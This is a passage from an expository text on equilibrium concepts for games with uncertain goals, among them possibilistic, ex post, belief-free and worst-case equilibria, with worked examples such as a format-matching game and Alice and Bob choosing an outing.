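For agent 1, (X, X) fails to be an equilibrium only if agent 2 is DIFFER, so its necessity is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. (Y, Y) also fails if agent 2 is PREFER-X, which lowers its necessity to 0.4. In the other two profiles, each agent knows from its own goal that it would gain by switching.

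Degrees of this kind amount to a series of nested candidate sets. An outcome has a necessity of at least λ exactly when it is an equilibrium in every game to which at least one agent gives a degree above 1 − λ. When this threshold is high, agent 1's set contains only MATCH for agent 2, and (Y, Y) meets the condition. Once the threshold is low enough to admit PREFER-X, (Y, Y) fails it. If all the degrees are 0 or 1, each agent has a single candidate set, and an outcome with necessity 1 is a necessary equilibrium for all of these sets together.

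### Alice and Bob go out

In the main example, Alice and Bob can each go to a sports game or to the theatre. Both care most about going together and don't mind where. If they go separately, Alice would rather be at the theatre and Bob at the game. Going to the game together and going to the theatre together are therefore both equilibria. The worst outcome for both is Alice going to the game and Bob to the theatre.

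Each of them has some beliefs about the other's goals, with a degree of certainty attached. Alice is certain to degree 0.8 that the game together gives Bob his highest utility, but only to degree 0.3 that the theatre together does. She is fully certain that the game is at least his second priority. Bob is certain to degree 0.9 that Alice's first priority is to go out together, wherever they go, and to degree 0.6 that she otherwise prefers the theatre. A list of goals gets a possibility of 1 minus the highest certainty of any belief it contradicts. For instance, any list on which the game together is not Bob's favourite has a possibility of at most 0.2 for Alice. The results are as follows:

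| Outcome | Necessity for Alice | Necessity for Bob | nec |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both at the game | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Both at the theatre | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Alice at the theatre, Bob at the game | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Alice at the game, Bob at the theatre | 0 | 0 | 0 |

De Clercq and colleagues suggest using this ranking to choose between equilibria. They use Thomas Schelling's idea of a focal point, an equilibrium that stands out for some reason other than its payoffs. In this example, the focal point is going to the game together, because Alice and Bob are jointly more certain that it is an equilibrium.

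However, neither Alice nor Bob can see the last column. Alice is more certain about the game, but Bob is certain to degree 0.9 about both evenings, so he can't use his numbers to choose between them. To choose the game, he would have to know that Alice has doubts about the theatre, and the framework can't express such knowledge. De Clercq and colleagues also consider the case in which Bob's beliefs mirror Alice's, so that he is certain to degree 0.8 about the theatre and 0.3 about the game. Both evenings then get 0.3 in the last column. If each of them went where their own certainty was greater, Alice would go to the game and Bob to the theatre, which is the outcome they both like least.

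De Clercq and colleagues acknowledge that they do not model agents' beliefs about each other's beliefs. When goals are known, a pure equilibrium can rest on common knowledge that everyone plays a best response, meaning that each agent knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. De Clercq and colleagues use the weaker condition that every agent believes that every agent plays a best response. Harsanyi's types could encode the higher-order beliefs, but they leave these out for simplicity and expect that including them would make the computations harder.

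An agent's beliefs about what the other agent believes can matter a good deal for what the agents do. Suppose that two MATCH agents are each certain of the other's goal, so (X, X) and (Y, Y) both have necessity 1. If agent 1 also believes that agent 2 mistakes it for a PREFER-X agent, it should expect agent 2 to choose X, and so choose X itself. The degrees would not predict this choice, because they are the same for both profiles.

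### False beliefs and real equilibria

The agents' beliefs may be wrong. In another version of the example, Bob knows Alice's goals exactly, but Alice is certain that Bob's first priority is the game with her and his second is the game alone. In fact he would enjoy the theatre with her just as much. The game together still has necessity 1, because Alice's mistake doesn't affect whether Bob would want to leave the game.

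Going to the theatre together is also an equilibrium, and Bob knows it. Alice is certain that he would leave, so its necessity and possibility are both 0 for her. False beliefs can therefore make an agent certain that a real equilibrium is not one. Conversation may correct such beliefs. If Bob suggests the theatre and Alice assumes that he only makes sensible suggestions, she learns that she was wrong about him.

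But as long as every agent knows its own goal, any outcome with a positive degree is an actual equilibrium, even if agents have false beliefs about each other's goals. If an outcome is not an equilibrium, at least one agent would gain by switching. That agent knows this, so its own degree is 0, and so is the minimum across agents.

An outside analyst has no such guarantee. Suppose that in the format game agent 1 is MATCH and agent 2 is PREFER-X. An auditor with the small candidate set calls (Y, Y) a possible equilibrium, although agent 2 would leave it. Agent 2, knowing its own objective, gives (Y, Y) a possibility of 0. Agent 1 is in no better position than the auditor, and if it is wrongly certain that agent 2 is MATCH, its degree for (Y, Y) is 1. The guarantee comes from consulting every agent, including any that has a reason to leave. Someone who could do that could instead ask each agent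 whether it would gain by switching, and learn which outcomes are equilibria without using degrees. The degrees also show how far the other agents can rely on an equilibrium.

The argument also fails for agents that are unsure of their own goals. Such an agent might give (Y, Y) a positive degree even if switching would serve its real goal better.

### Whose 0.4, and why the minimum

Taking the minimum over agents compares Alice's certainty with Bob's, so their degrees must be on the same scale. Suppose Alice gives the game 0.8 and the theatre 0.3, while Bob gives the game 0.4 and the theatre 0.7. The minimum is 0.4 for the game and 0.3 for the theatre, so the game ranks higher. If Bob has the same beliefs but tends to use lower numbers, and gives the game 0.2 instead of 0.4, the theatre ranks higher. Possibility theory uses the degrees mainly to rank states, and a ranking doesn't determine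 which of Bob's numbers is right.

This problem has little effect on the result in the original example. Bob's degrees of certainty are equal for the two outcomes and Alice's is higher for the game, so relabelling Bob's degrees cannot put the theatre ahead. In general, relabelling cannot reverse the order of two outcomes if no agent is more certain of the second than of the first. When the agents disagree about the order, the result depends on a common scale, which somebody would have to establish.

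An outcome is an equilibrium only if every agent plays a best response, and in possibility theory the necessity that several things are all true is the lowest of their separate necessities. If an observer is certain to degree 0.9 that each of ten agents plays a best response, the necessity that the outcome is an equilibrium is also 0.9. With independent probabilities of 0.9, the probability of an equilibrium would be 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. A necessity of 0.9 should therefore not be read as a 10% risk of failure.

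The degree of possibility that a profile is an equilibrium can be found by checking each agent separately only if the agents' goals are not linked, as with possible equilibria. De Clercq and colleagues exclude such links by giving each agent's list of goals its own degree and each game the lowest of its agents' degrees.

Taking the minimum across the believers is more of a choice. The degree then depends only on the least certain agent, so an outcome that nine agents are sure of and one doubts can get the same degree as an outcome that all ten doubt. This makes sense if one doubter can spoil coordination. Otherwise, one could break ties by looking at the agents whose certainty differs between the two outcomes.

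### Computing the degrees

The number of conceivable games is doubly exponential in the number of variables, so there are too many to list with their degrees. De Clercq and colleagues prove, as their main theorem, that logical deduction from the agents' stated beliefs gives the same answers. To show with certainty λ that Bob plays a best response, it is enough to find a suitable utility level. Alice's beliefs held with certainty at least λ must imply that the outcome gives Bob at least this level and that none of his alternatives would give him more. In the example, Alice believes with certainty 0.8 that going to the game together gives Bob the highest possible level, so no alternative could give him more.

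The computation can still be hard. Deciding whether a Boolean game has a pure equilibrium is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, which means that the problem is in the class Σ₂ᵖ and is at least as hard as any other problem in it. Σ₂ᵖ is one level above NP, the class of problems for which every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly. In a Σ₂ᵖ problem, the task is to decide whether some object passes every test in a set, where each single test is quick to check. The equilibrium problem has this form because an outcome must be checked against every possible deviation, and an agent with thirty variables has more than a billion of them.

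De Clercq and colleagues prove that deciding whether some outcome has a necessity of at least λ is also Σ₂ᵖ-complete for any λ above 0, and that the same is true for possibility. The problems are Σ₂ᵖ-hard because they include ordinary Boolean games as the special case in which every agent knows the others' goals. They are in Σ₂ᵖ because a nondeterministic algorithm can guess an outcome and check it with polynomially many queries to an NP oracle.

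Uncertainty about goals therefore adds work without moving the problem into a harder complexity class. Checking each agent's best response from every agent's point of view takes n² checks, where an ordinary game needs n. De Clercq and colleagues think it plausible, based on experiments with Boolean games in which the goals are known, that answer set programming, a technique for solving logical search problems, could handle medium-sized games.

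### Sets of utility functions

The first framework records only what is sufficient or necessary for an agent to reach a given utility level, so it can't express everything another agent might know. For example, Alice may know that Bob would rather go to the beach without her dog than with it, but not how much he likes either. De Clercq and colleagues therefore developed a variant that represents what one agent knows about another as a set of utility functions the other might have. Comparisons are easy to state in this variant, but certainty is no longer graded. An outcome is a *known* equilibrium if every agent knows that all of them play best responses, and a *possible* equilibrium if every agent considers this possible.

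In their example, Alice and Bob share a car and can go to the beach, go to the forest or stay at home. They can't go to different places, and Alice decides whether the dog comes with her. These are their priorities:

| Priority | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| First (utility 1) | Forest with Bob and the dog | Beach with Alice, no dog |
| Second (utility 2/3) | Beach with Bob and the dog | Beach with Alice |
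| Third (utility 1/3) | Having the dog with her | Forest with Alice |

Alice knows that Bob's utility is at most 2/3 if she brings the dog, and at least 2/3 if they both go to the beach. Bob knows that Alice is unhappy without the dog, and he wrongly believes that the beach with him and the dog is her first choice. The beach with the dog is the only known equilibrium. The forest with the dog is a possible equilibrium but not a known one, because Alice knows nothing about how Bob feels about the forest.

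Besides these two outings, the game has a third true equilibrium, in which both stay at home and Alice has the dog with her. Every goal of Bob's requires Alice to go out, so he gains nothing by leaving alone, and Alice can't get more than 1/3 while he stays. This outcome is also a possible equilibrium, since neither can rule out that the other is content with it. De Clercq and colleagues list only the two outings, both as true equilibria and as possible ones.

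Deciding whether a known or a possible equilibrium exists is again Σ₂ᵖ-complete.

### Negotiation with unequal knowledge

In *Multilateral Negotiation in Boolean Games with Incomplete Information Using Generalized Possibilistic Logic*, De Clercq, Schockaert and colleagues used a simple bargaining protocol to study how not knowing the others' goals hurts an agent. They concluded that knowledgeable agents can get better outcomes than others. The later account by De Clercq and colleagues supports this with proofs and small worked cases, without simulated negotiations.

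The agents take turns. One proposes an outcome, and the next must either accept it or make a counteroffer, until nobody has a counteroffer left. A counteroffer must make the agent proposing it better off. It may make others worse off, but each of them must still get more than the proposing agent would have got from the offer it rejected.

Suppose Alice opens with the forest and the dog, which gives her 1 and Bob 1/3. Bob would most like the beach without the dog, but this would give Alice 0, which is not more than 1/3. He may propose the beach with the dog, which gives them 2/3 each. Alice has no permitted reply, so they agree on it.

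With full information, every counteroffer raises the lowest utility among the agents for whom the two offers differ. The talks therefore end, and only at an outcome that allows no further counteroffer of this kind. The first proposer still has an advantage. If the only two such outcomes give the agents utilities of (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1), the first agent proposes the one it prefers and the other has to accept.

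With incomplete information, an agent may make a counteroffer only if it knows that the rule allows that counteroffer. Suppose Alice knows nothing about Bob's goals, and Bob first offers the beach without the dog, which gives him 1 and her 0. The rule would allow her to counter with the beach with the dog, since Bob would still get 2/3, but she can't know this, so she has to accept 0. In general, an agent that knows nothing about some other agent's preferences has to accept every offer.

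The loss is this large in large part because of the rules. Alice could get 1/3 by staying at home with the dog, and would refuse Bob's offer if she were free to walk away. De Clercq and colleagues note that the game can include this option. They also mention an alternative rule that allows any counteroffer not known to be illegal, but penalizes those that turn out to be. Alice could then propose the beach with the dog and risk the penalty. The example still shows that ignorance can lead to a large loss when the burden of proof is on the agent that objects.

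It would also be useful for an agent to know what the other agent knows. Suppose the possible outcomes give agents 1 and 2 payoffs of (0.6, 0.4), (0.4, 0.6) and (1, 0.2). Agent 1 can safely propose the first. It can also propose the third, and gets 1 if agent 2 doesn't realise that it has a permitted reply. If agent 2 does realise this, it replies with (0.4, 0.6), and agent 1 gets 0.4 instead of the 0.6 from the safe proposal.

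These results about incomplete information require that no agent has ruled out another's true utility function. If agents hold false beliefs, each may think its own proposal is a permitted reply to the other's, and the talks can cycle forever.

### Limiting the probability of failure

If the agents' possible payoffs have probabilities, one can require that an arrangement be stable in most cases. A *correlated equilibrium* is a probability distribution over profiles. A coordinator draws a profile from it and tells each agent only its own part, and no agent gains by disobeying. A chance-constrained version requires that the instructions be worth following with at least a chosen probability, such as 90%.

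Suppose each agent in the format game is independently MATCH with probability 0.9 and PREFER-X with probability 0.1. If the coordinator tells both to choose Y, each agent is willing to obey with probability 0.9, but the probability that both are willing is only 0.81. The instruction therefore meets a 90% requirement applied to each agent separately but fails one applied to both together. Tossing a coin to choose between (X, X) and (Y, Y) doesn't help, because an agent told to choose Y knows that the other was told the same, and a PREFER-X agent will still disobey.

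An unlikely candidate goal matters less here than it does for necessary equilibrium. If agent 2's goal is DIFFER with probability 0.05 and otherwise MATCH or PREFER-X, then (X, X) is still an equilibrium with probability 0.95. But the coordinator now needs a source of probabilities for the goals, as Harsanyi's players do.

### Acting on degrees of possibility

De Clercq and colleagues use possibility to judge outcomes from the perspective of someone who knows all the agents' beliefs. In *Possibilistic games with incomplete information*, the agents themselves use it to choose their actions. The paper keeps the types of Harsanyi's model but replaces the common prior with a single possibility distribution over them. An agent scores an action against each type of opponent as the larger of the action's utility and 1 minus the type's degree of possibility, then judges the action by its lowest score.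 A bad result against an implausible type therefore has little effect on how the agent judges the action.

In the rule from Harsanyi's version of the format game, MATCH agents choose Y and PREFER-X agents choose X. Let MATCH have degree 1 and PREFER-X degree 0.6. A MATCH agent that chooses Y gets utility 1/2 against another MATCH agent, for a score of 1/2. Against a PREFER-X agent it gets utility 0, but the score is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, so its lowest score is 0.4. If it chose X, it would get utility 0 against a MATCH agent, whose type is fully possible, so its lowest score would be 0. MATCH agents therefore do better with Y, and PREFER-X agents do better with X, so the rule is an equilibrium.

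If the two degrees are swapped, the lowest score is 0 for Y and 0.4 for X, so a MATCH agent switches to X. The switch depends only on which type is more plausible, whereas with probabilities it came when the chance of meeting a PREFER-X agent rose above 1/3.

Every game of this kind has an equivalent ordinary game with complete information, much as Harsanyi's games do. Deciding whether a pure equilibrium exists is NP-hard, but a mixed equilibrium that uses degrees of possibility instead of probabilities can be found in time polynomial in the size of the game.

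These games need only rankings of outcomes and of types, which is less than Harsanyi's model requires. But an agent that takes the larger of a utility and a degree of plausibility must rank both on one scale. For example, it must judge whether settling for format Y is better or worse than a failure that happens only against an opponent it finds fairly implausible.

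## Strategies that remain in equilibrium once goals are revealed

A necessary equilibrium fixes one choice for each agent, whatever the agent wants. But most agents know their own goals and can choose differently for different ones. Suppose that each agent i follows a rule σᵢ, which assigns a choice σᵢ(uᵢ) to every goal uᵢ that the agent might have. The rules form an *ex post equilibrium* if, for every goal assignment u in the candidate set, every agent i and every alternative a,

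uᵢ(σᵢ(uᵢ), σ₋ᵢ(u₋ᵢ)) ≥ uᵢ(a, σ₋ᵢ(u₋ᵢ)),

where σ₋ᵢ(u₋ᵢ) stands for the choices that the other agents' rules assign to their goals. In other words, the choices form a Nash equilibrium whatever the goals turn out to be. If all the agents published their goals after choosing, none of them would want to change its choice.

Each agent's rule can depend only on that agent's own goal. If the rules could depend on everyone's goals, the agents could play an equilibrium of the actual game, so an ex post equilibrium would exist for every candidate set of finite games.

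If each rule σᵢ gives the same choice for every uᵢ, the inequality becomes the definition of a necessary equilibrium. Necessary equilibria are therefore the ex post equilibria in which no agent's choice depends on its goal.

A choice is *dominant* if it is at least as good for the agent as any alternative, whatever the others do. Rules that always pick a dominant choice form an ex post equilibrium. The choices in an ex post equilibrium need not be dominant, because each only has to be a best response to what the others' rules prescribe. The two requirements coincide for agent 1 when there are two agents with unlinked goals and agent 2's rule prescribes each of agent 2's actions for some goal. Agent 1's choice must then be a best response to all of those actions, which makes it dominant.

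### The two candidate sets

In the small set of the format game, the only ex post equilibrium is for both agents to follow the rule "always choose X". A PREFER-X agent chooses X whatever the other agent does. A MATCH agent may be facing a PREFER-X agent, so it has to choose X too. X is not dominant for a MATCH agent, which would do better choosing Y if the other agent chose Y. A MATCH agent therefore has to trust the other to follow its rule, although it doesn't need to know the other's goal.

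Under Harsanyi's lottery, there was also an equilibrium in which MATCH agents choose Y, provided that the probability of PREFER-X was at most 1/3. That equilibrium is not ex post, because a MATCH agent that chose Y and then learned it had faced a PREFER-X agent would have received 0, when choosing X would have given it 2.

If agent 1 is certainly PREFER-X and agent 2 can have any of the three goals, there is an ex post equilibrium but no necessary equilibrium. In the ex post equilibrium, agent 1 chooses X, and agent 2 chooses X if it is MATCH or PREFER-X and Y if it is DIFFER. A necessary equilibrium would require agent 2 to make the same choice whatever its goal, and no single choice suits both a PREFER-X agent and a DIFFER agent.

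The large set has no ex post equilibrium, even if the agents randomise. If agent 2 is PREFER-X, it chooses X, and a MATCH agent 1 must then choose X with probability 1, since any probability it gives to Y lowers its payoff. If agent 2 is DIFFER, the game has only one equilibrium, in which a MATCH agent 1 chooses X with probability 1/2. Agent 1 doesn't know whether agent 2 is PREFER-X or DIFFER, so it must choose X with the same probability in both cases and can't satisfy both conditions.

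Now suppose agent 2 is never DIFFER when agent 1 is MATCH. Five assignments remain, and the rules from the previous example work for all of them, with agent 1 always choosing X. There is still no necessary equilibrium, but this link between the agents' goals creates an ex post equilibrium where there was none.

### Equilibrium for every belief

Agents in an ex post equilibrium don't need a prior. Each choice is a best response for every combination of goals the others might have, so it is also a best response on average, whatever probabilities the agent gives to those combinations. Conversely, if the agents' rules form an equilibrium for all beliefs, they also do so when the agents are certain of each other's goals, which is the ex post condition. The beliefs don't have to come from a common prior. An agent also has no reason to seek information about the others' goals, since its choice would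 stay the same.

The drawback is that ex post equilibria often don't exist, even when the agents' beliefs would determine what to do. In the large set, suppose that the goals are independent, that agent 1 is PREFER-X with probability 0.6 and otherwise MATCH, and that both agents know this. If agent 2 is DIFFER with probability 0.2, a MATCH agent 1 chooses X in equilibrium, because it expects agent 2 to choose X at least 80% of the time. If the probability of DIFFER is 0.8, a MATCH agent 1 chooses Y in the only equilibrium, getting 0.8 instead of the 0.4 it would get from X. Each prior determines what a MATCH agent 1 should choose, but the choices differ, so no single rule is right under both priors.

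Hörner and Lovo (2009), in *Belief-Free Equilibria in Games with Incomplete Information*, call this kind of robustness extreme because the strategies must be best replies for all possible beliefs, not only those close to some starting point. Requiring each agent only to maximise its worst-case payoff restores the existence of equilibrium.

### Auctions and other designed games

Economists use "ex ante" for the stage before agents learn their private information, "interim" for the stage when each knows only its own, and "ex post" for the stage when everything is public. Holmstrom and Myerson (1983), in *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules with Incomplete Information*, compared six concepts of efficiency that differ in the stage at which welfare is evaluated and in whether incentives are taken into account.

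Ex post equilibrium became a tool of mechanism design, the study of rules under which agents with private information produce a desired result. Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean used it in 1985 to analyze sales in which a buyer's value for the good depends on what other buyers know. Telling the truth is generally not a dominant strategy in their mechanism, but it is an ex post equilibrium under certain conditions.

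Suppose two firms bid for a licence. Each has a private estimate, θ₁ or θ₂, and the licence is worth θ₁ + θ₂/2 to firm 1 and θ₂ + θ₁/2 to firm 2. Both report their estimates, and the firm with the higher report wins and pays 1.5 times the other's report. If firm 2 is truthful, winning gives firm 1 a profit of θ₁ + θ₂/2 − 1.5θ₂ = θ₁ − θ₂. This is positive exactly when firm 1's estimate is higher, so firm 1 does best to tell the truth, whatever θ₂ is. The same holds for firm 2.

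Firm 1 can lose out by telling the truth if firm 2 lies. Suppose firm 1's estimate is 4 and firm 2's is 10, but firm 2 reports 5. The licence is worth 9 to firm 1 and would cost it 7.5, but firm 1 loses the auction if it truthfully reports 4.

In *An Introduction into Robust Mechanism Design*, Bergemann and Morris (2012) write that mechanisms that are optimal in theory are often too complicated to use in practice. Critics have traced this to the mechanisms' dependence on details that the designer won't know. Researchers had responded, somewhat ad hoc, by requiring simpler mechanisms or stronger solution concepts. Bergemann and Morris wanted to derive such requirements by assuming less about what everybody knows. They started from Robert Wilson's 1987 complaint that game theorists treat too much as common knowledge, including one agent's probabilities for another's preferences.

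Much of the literature assumes that an agent's beliefs about the others correspond one-to-one with its own valuation. Some well-known results, in which a seller captures the entire gain from trade, depend on this assumption. Bergemann and Morris report that Zvika Neeman showed these results fail once agents with the same valuation can hold different beliefs.

Ex post incentives are enough to make a mechanism work in equilibrium whatever the agents believe. In *Robust mechanism design*, Bergemann and Morris find that they are also necessary if the designer is implementing a function, which assigns exactly one outcome to each combination of goals. This is because an agent could be certain about the others' goals. If an agent with this belief would gain by imitating an agent with a different goal, the mechanism fails for that belief. Ruling out all such gains gives the ex post condition.

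The equivalence can fail if the designer would accept several outcomes for the same goals. The designer can then let the choice among those outcomes depend on what the agents believe, and the mechanism may succeed for every belief even though no fixed choice satisfies the ex post condition. The equivalence holds if each agent's payoff is linear in money and the designer cares only about who gets what and can set payments freely. It can fail if the payments must sum to zero, because one agent's payment then limits what the others can receive.

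If each agent's payoff depends only on the outcome and its own goal, ex post implementation is equivalent to implementation in dominant strategies. When agents report their goals truthfully, every possible report is made under some goal, so truthful reporting must be a best response to every report the others could make. In the format game, payoffs also depend only on the agent's own goal and the two choices. But if both agents always choose X, X need not be dominant, because it only has to be a best response to X and not to Y.

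When no ex post equilibrium exists, one can use belief-free rationalizability, a weaker concept that also requires no prior. Bergemann and Morris (2017) define it in *Belief-free rationalizability and informational robustness* by deleting actions in rounds. Each round removes, for an agent with a given goal, every action that is not a best response to any conjecture about the others' possible goals and remaining actions. For the large set, this deletes only Y for PREFER-X agents. For MATCH and DIFFER agents, either format is still a best response to some conjecture.

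### Repeated play with unknown payoffs

Hörner and Lovo study two players who play a repeated game and discount later payoffs somewhat. The players observe each other's actions, but neither may know exactly which game it is. In a *belief-free equilibrium*, the players' strategies, given their private information, form a subgame-perfect equilibrium of the actual repeated game, whatever that game is. Each strategy is therefore a best response after every possible history, so the ex post condition holds throughout the game.

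Repeating a game can create ex post equilibria even when a single round has none. In an example from Hörner and Lovo, two players choose between T and B in a prisoner's dilemma. In one state, T means cooperating and B means defecting, and in the other state the meanings are reversed. Only player 1 knows the state. Each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 1 + G, and the cooperator gets −L. In a single round, defecting is always better, but player 2 doesn't know which action is defecting, so there is no ex post equilibrium. Over many rounds, player 1 can reveal the state, and both can cooperate. A false report would leave them both defecting and getting 0.

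Cooperation also needs a threat of punishment, and punishing is harder when the punisher does not know the state. If player 2 always plays B, player 1 gets at most 0 in the first state but can get 1 + G in the second, where B is the cooperative action. If player 2 instead plays T and B with equal probability, player 1 gets at most (1 + G)/2 in either state, which is a punishment if G is below 1.

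Hörner and Lovo identify two conditions that the payoffs in any belief-free equilibrium must satisfy. First, each player must have a strategy that would hold the other player to no more than the other's equilibrium payoff in every state consistent with its own private information. Second, no player can gain by acting as if it had different private information. Their main theorem is a near-converse, which states that any combination of payoffs in the interior of the set that meets both conditions is the outcome of some belief-free equilibrium, provided that the players are patient enough.

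The proof is difficult because a player might believe that the other has lied about its information, and so no longer want to play its part. Hörner and Lovo have the players report their information repeatedly. A player who thinks the last report was false still expects the next one to be true, and loses less by going along with the false report for one round than by deviating and suffering a long punishment.

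The theorem applies to the two cases that rule out an ex post equilibrium in the large set. Suppose agent 1 is certainly MATCH and agent 2 is PREFER-X or DIFFER. If agent 2 is PREFER-X, they can play (X, X) nearly always, for almost 2 each. If agent 2 is DIFFER, they can play (X, X) in 35% of rounds, (X, Y) in 55% and (Y, Y) in 10%, which gives agent 1 an average of 0.8 and agent 2 an average of 0.55. Agent 1 can punish by choosing X or Y with equal probability, which holds a DIFFER agent to 0.5 and a PREFER-X agent to 1.5. Agent 2 can hold agent 1 to 2/3. A DIFFER agent that posed as PREFER-X would get almost nothing, and a PREFER-X agent that posed as DIFFER would get 0.7. Sufficiently patient agents therefore have a belief-free equilibrium with these payoffs. The theorem does not apply to the whole large set, because two MATCH agents always get the same payoff, so the set of suitable payoffs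 has no interior.

Belief-free equilibria can also fail to exist. In another example, player 1 chooses up or down and knows the state, and player 2 chooses left or right and doesn't:

| Players' choices | Payoffs in state 1 | Payoffs in state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Up, left | 10, −4 | 0, 0 |
| Up, right | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Down, left | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| Down, right | 0, 0 | 10, −4 |

If player 2 knew the state, it could guarantee itself a payoff of at least 0, so a belief-free equilibrium must give it at least 0 in each state. The outcome that gives player 2 a payoff of −4 can then occur at most a fifth of the time, which limits player 1's average payoff to 14/5 in each state. But if player 1 ignored its information and chose up or down with equal probability, it would average at least 3 in one of the two states, whatever player 2 did. Player 1 would therefore gain by deviating in that state, so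 the game has no belief-free equilibrium.

The prospects are better in many standard economic models. In most auctions, for instance, bidders don't need to know each other's values to share the wins at a price below anyone's possible value, or to punish a deviator by bidding above every possible value. A follow-up, *Belief-free equilibria in games with incomplete information*, extends the analysis to any number of players and gives necessary and sufficient conditions on their information for suitable payoffs to exist.

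### Deciding what to reveal

The ex post condition compares payoffs within each game separately, so it requires only an order of preference over outcomes. *Boolean Observation Games* (van Ditmarsch and Simon, 2024) uses it where agents either win or lose. Each player privately observes the values of some true-or-false variables, which it can't change, and chooses which values to reveal and to whom. Its goal concerns who ends up knowing what. If all the goals are for players to learn things, revealing everything is a dominant strategy.

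Usually, a player has to compare strategies without knowing the values of the other variables. Van Ditmarsch and Simon consider four ways to compare them, including by their worst results and by their best. The strictest counts a deviation as profitable if it does better in at least one situation that the player can't rule out. They prove that rules leave no profitable deviation in this sense exactly when they give a Nash equilibrium for all values of the variables, so the resulting concept is a version of ex post equilibrium.

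In their main example, Tony and Maria each know only whether they themselves are in love with the other, and decide whether to say so. They have the same goal, and this is what it requires:

| Who is in love | Who has to reveal their feelings |
|---|---|
| Both | Both |
| Only Tony | Only Maria |
| Only Maria | Neither |
| Neither | Only Tony |

If Tony is in love, he should reveal his feelings only if Maria is in love too, but he doesn't know whether she is. No pair of rules wins in all four cases (both in love, neither, only Tony, or only Maria). Van Ditmarsch and Simon conclude that there is no equilibrium of the strictest kind, since a player who knew the facts would want to change a losing choice. But a loss can be an equilibrium if both players have chosen wrongly, because neither can turn it into a win by switching alone. Suppose Tony always reveals his feelings and Maria reveals hers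 only if she is in love. They win if both or neither are in love. In the other two cases both have chosen wrongly, so the rules are an ex post equilibrium even though Tony and Maria lose in half the cases.

Another of their games has no ex post equilibrium in rules that don't randomise. Two players called Odd and Even each look at a hidden coin and decide whether to show it to the other. Even wins if both or neither show their coins, and Odd wins otherwise. Whatever the coins are, the loser could have won by switching. If each player shows its coin only when it is heads, neither can predict the other, and neither can win in more cases by changing its rule. Once the coins are revealed, though, the loser will wish it had chosen differently.

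### Small doubts about a known game

Kajii and Morris (1995) use "robustness to incomplete information" in a different sense in *The Robustness of Equilibria to Incomplete Information*. They start with a known game and one of its equilibria, and ask whether the equilibrium survives if there is a small probability that the payoffs are different. They consider every game of incomplete information in which, with probability 1 − ε, the payoffs are those of the original game and each player knows its own payoffs. The equilibrium is robust if, for small enough ε, every such game has an equilibrium with nearly the same behaviour.

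Two MATCH agents that both choose Y fail this test. Suppose chance draws n from 0, 1, 2, … with probability ε(1 − ε)ⁿ. Agent 1 is PREFER-X if n is 0 and MATCH otherwise, and agent 2 is always MATCH. Agent 1 learns which of the sets {0}, {1, 2}, {3, 4}, … contains n, and agent 2 learns which of the sets {0, 1}, {2, 3}, … contains n.

If n is 0, agent 1 chooses X. If agent 2 learns that n is 0 or 1, it assigns 0 a probability of more than 1/2. A MATCH agent will choose X if it assigns a probability of only 1/3 to the other choosing X, so agent 2 chooses X too. If agent 1 learns that n is 1 or 2, it thinks 1 is more likely. Agent 2 chooses X when n is 1, so agent 1 does too. The same argument applies to each later number in turn, so both agents always choose X, however small ε is.

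This can happen only if the agents' information is linked. In Harsanyi's lottery, MATCH agents could keep choosing Y when PREFER-X was unlikely because the agents' goals were independent. Kajii and Morris show that every strict equilibrium, in which each player would lose by deviating, is robust if signals must be independent.

They also prove that an equilibrium is robust if the players' thresholds for it add up to less than 1. A player's threshold is how likely it must think the others are to play their parts of the equilibrium before it always wants to play its own. For two MATCH agents, each threshold is 1/3 for (X, X), which is therefore robust, and 2/3 for (Y, Y). In almost all games with two players and two actions, exactly one equilibrium is robust. With more players there may be none, and even a game's only equilibrium may not be robust.

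Neither kind of robustness implies the other. If the candidate set contains only the game between two MATCH agents, (Y, Y) is an ex post equilibrium, but it doesn't survive small doubts of the kind just described. (X, X) survives these doubts, even if they include a small probability that agent 2 is DIFFER, but it is not an ex post equilibrium once the candidate set includes DIFFER.

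## Equilibrium among agents that plan for the worst case

In the large format game, no single choice by a MATCH agent 1 is right for every goal agent 2 might have. But a cautious agent can still choose the strategy whose lowest possible expected payoff is highest. In 2006, Michele Aghassi and Dimitris Bertsimas published a theory of games based on this rule. They took it from robust optimisation, a method in operations research for planning against the least favourable values in a given set without assigning them probabilities. Aghassi notes in *Robust optimization, game theory, and variational inequalities* that equilibria under this rule are guaranteed to exist, unlike ex post equilibria.

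### The model with and without private information

In the simpler version of the model, no agent has private information, and an agent may not even know its own payoffs. The agents know only the candidate set U, which Aghassi and Bertsimas call the uncertainty set. A profile s is a *worst-case equilibrium* if, for every agent i, sᵢ is a strategy x that maximises

min over u in U of uᵢ(x, s₋ᵢ),

where uᵢ stands for the expected payoff if anyone randomises. Aghassi and Bertsimas call this a robust-optimization equilibrium.

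For example, suppose the owners of two agents in the format game have left it unclear whether the goal is MATCH or PREFER-X. If the other agent chooses Y, then choosing X gives 0 if the goal is MATCH, and choosing Y gives 0 if the goal is PREFER-X. Tossing a fair coin gives an expected payoff of 1/2 under either goal, so a cautious agent randomises. In an ordinary game some pure choice is always a best response, but here only a mixture is, because it protects the agent against being wrong about its own goal.

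However, two such agents won't both toss coins, because against a partner that does, X gives at least 1 under either goal, and no other strategy guarantees as much. An agent's best response always chooses X with a probability of at least 1/2, and chooses X for certain if its partner chooses X with a probability above 1/3. The only worst-case equilibrium is therefore (X, X), which guarantees each agent 2.

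In the version with private information, each agent knows something that narrows the set, such as its own goal. As with ex post equilibrium, each agent follows a rule σᵢ from its own goal to a strategy. The rules form a worst-case equilibrium if, for every agent i and every goal uᵢ it might have, σᵢ(uᵢ) is a strategy x that maximises

min over u₋ᵢ compatible with uᵢ of uᵢ(x, σ₋ᵢ(u₋ᵢ)).

The agent knows how its partner would behave under each goal but not which goal the partner has, so it plans for the worst case across the possible goals. If its own payoffs are also partly unknown, it plans for the worst case across those too.

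The agents need no common prior, but they must all know the candidate set. Loizou (2015), in *Distributionally Robust Game Theory*, points out that the model also assumes common knowledge that everyone plans for the worst case. An agent that suspects its partner is an optimist would have to expect different behaviour.

### Why an equilibrium exists

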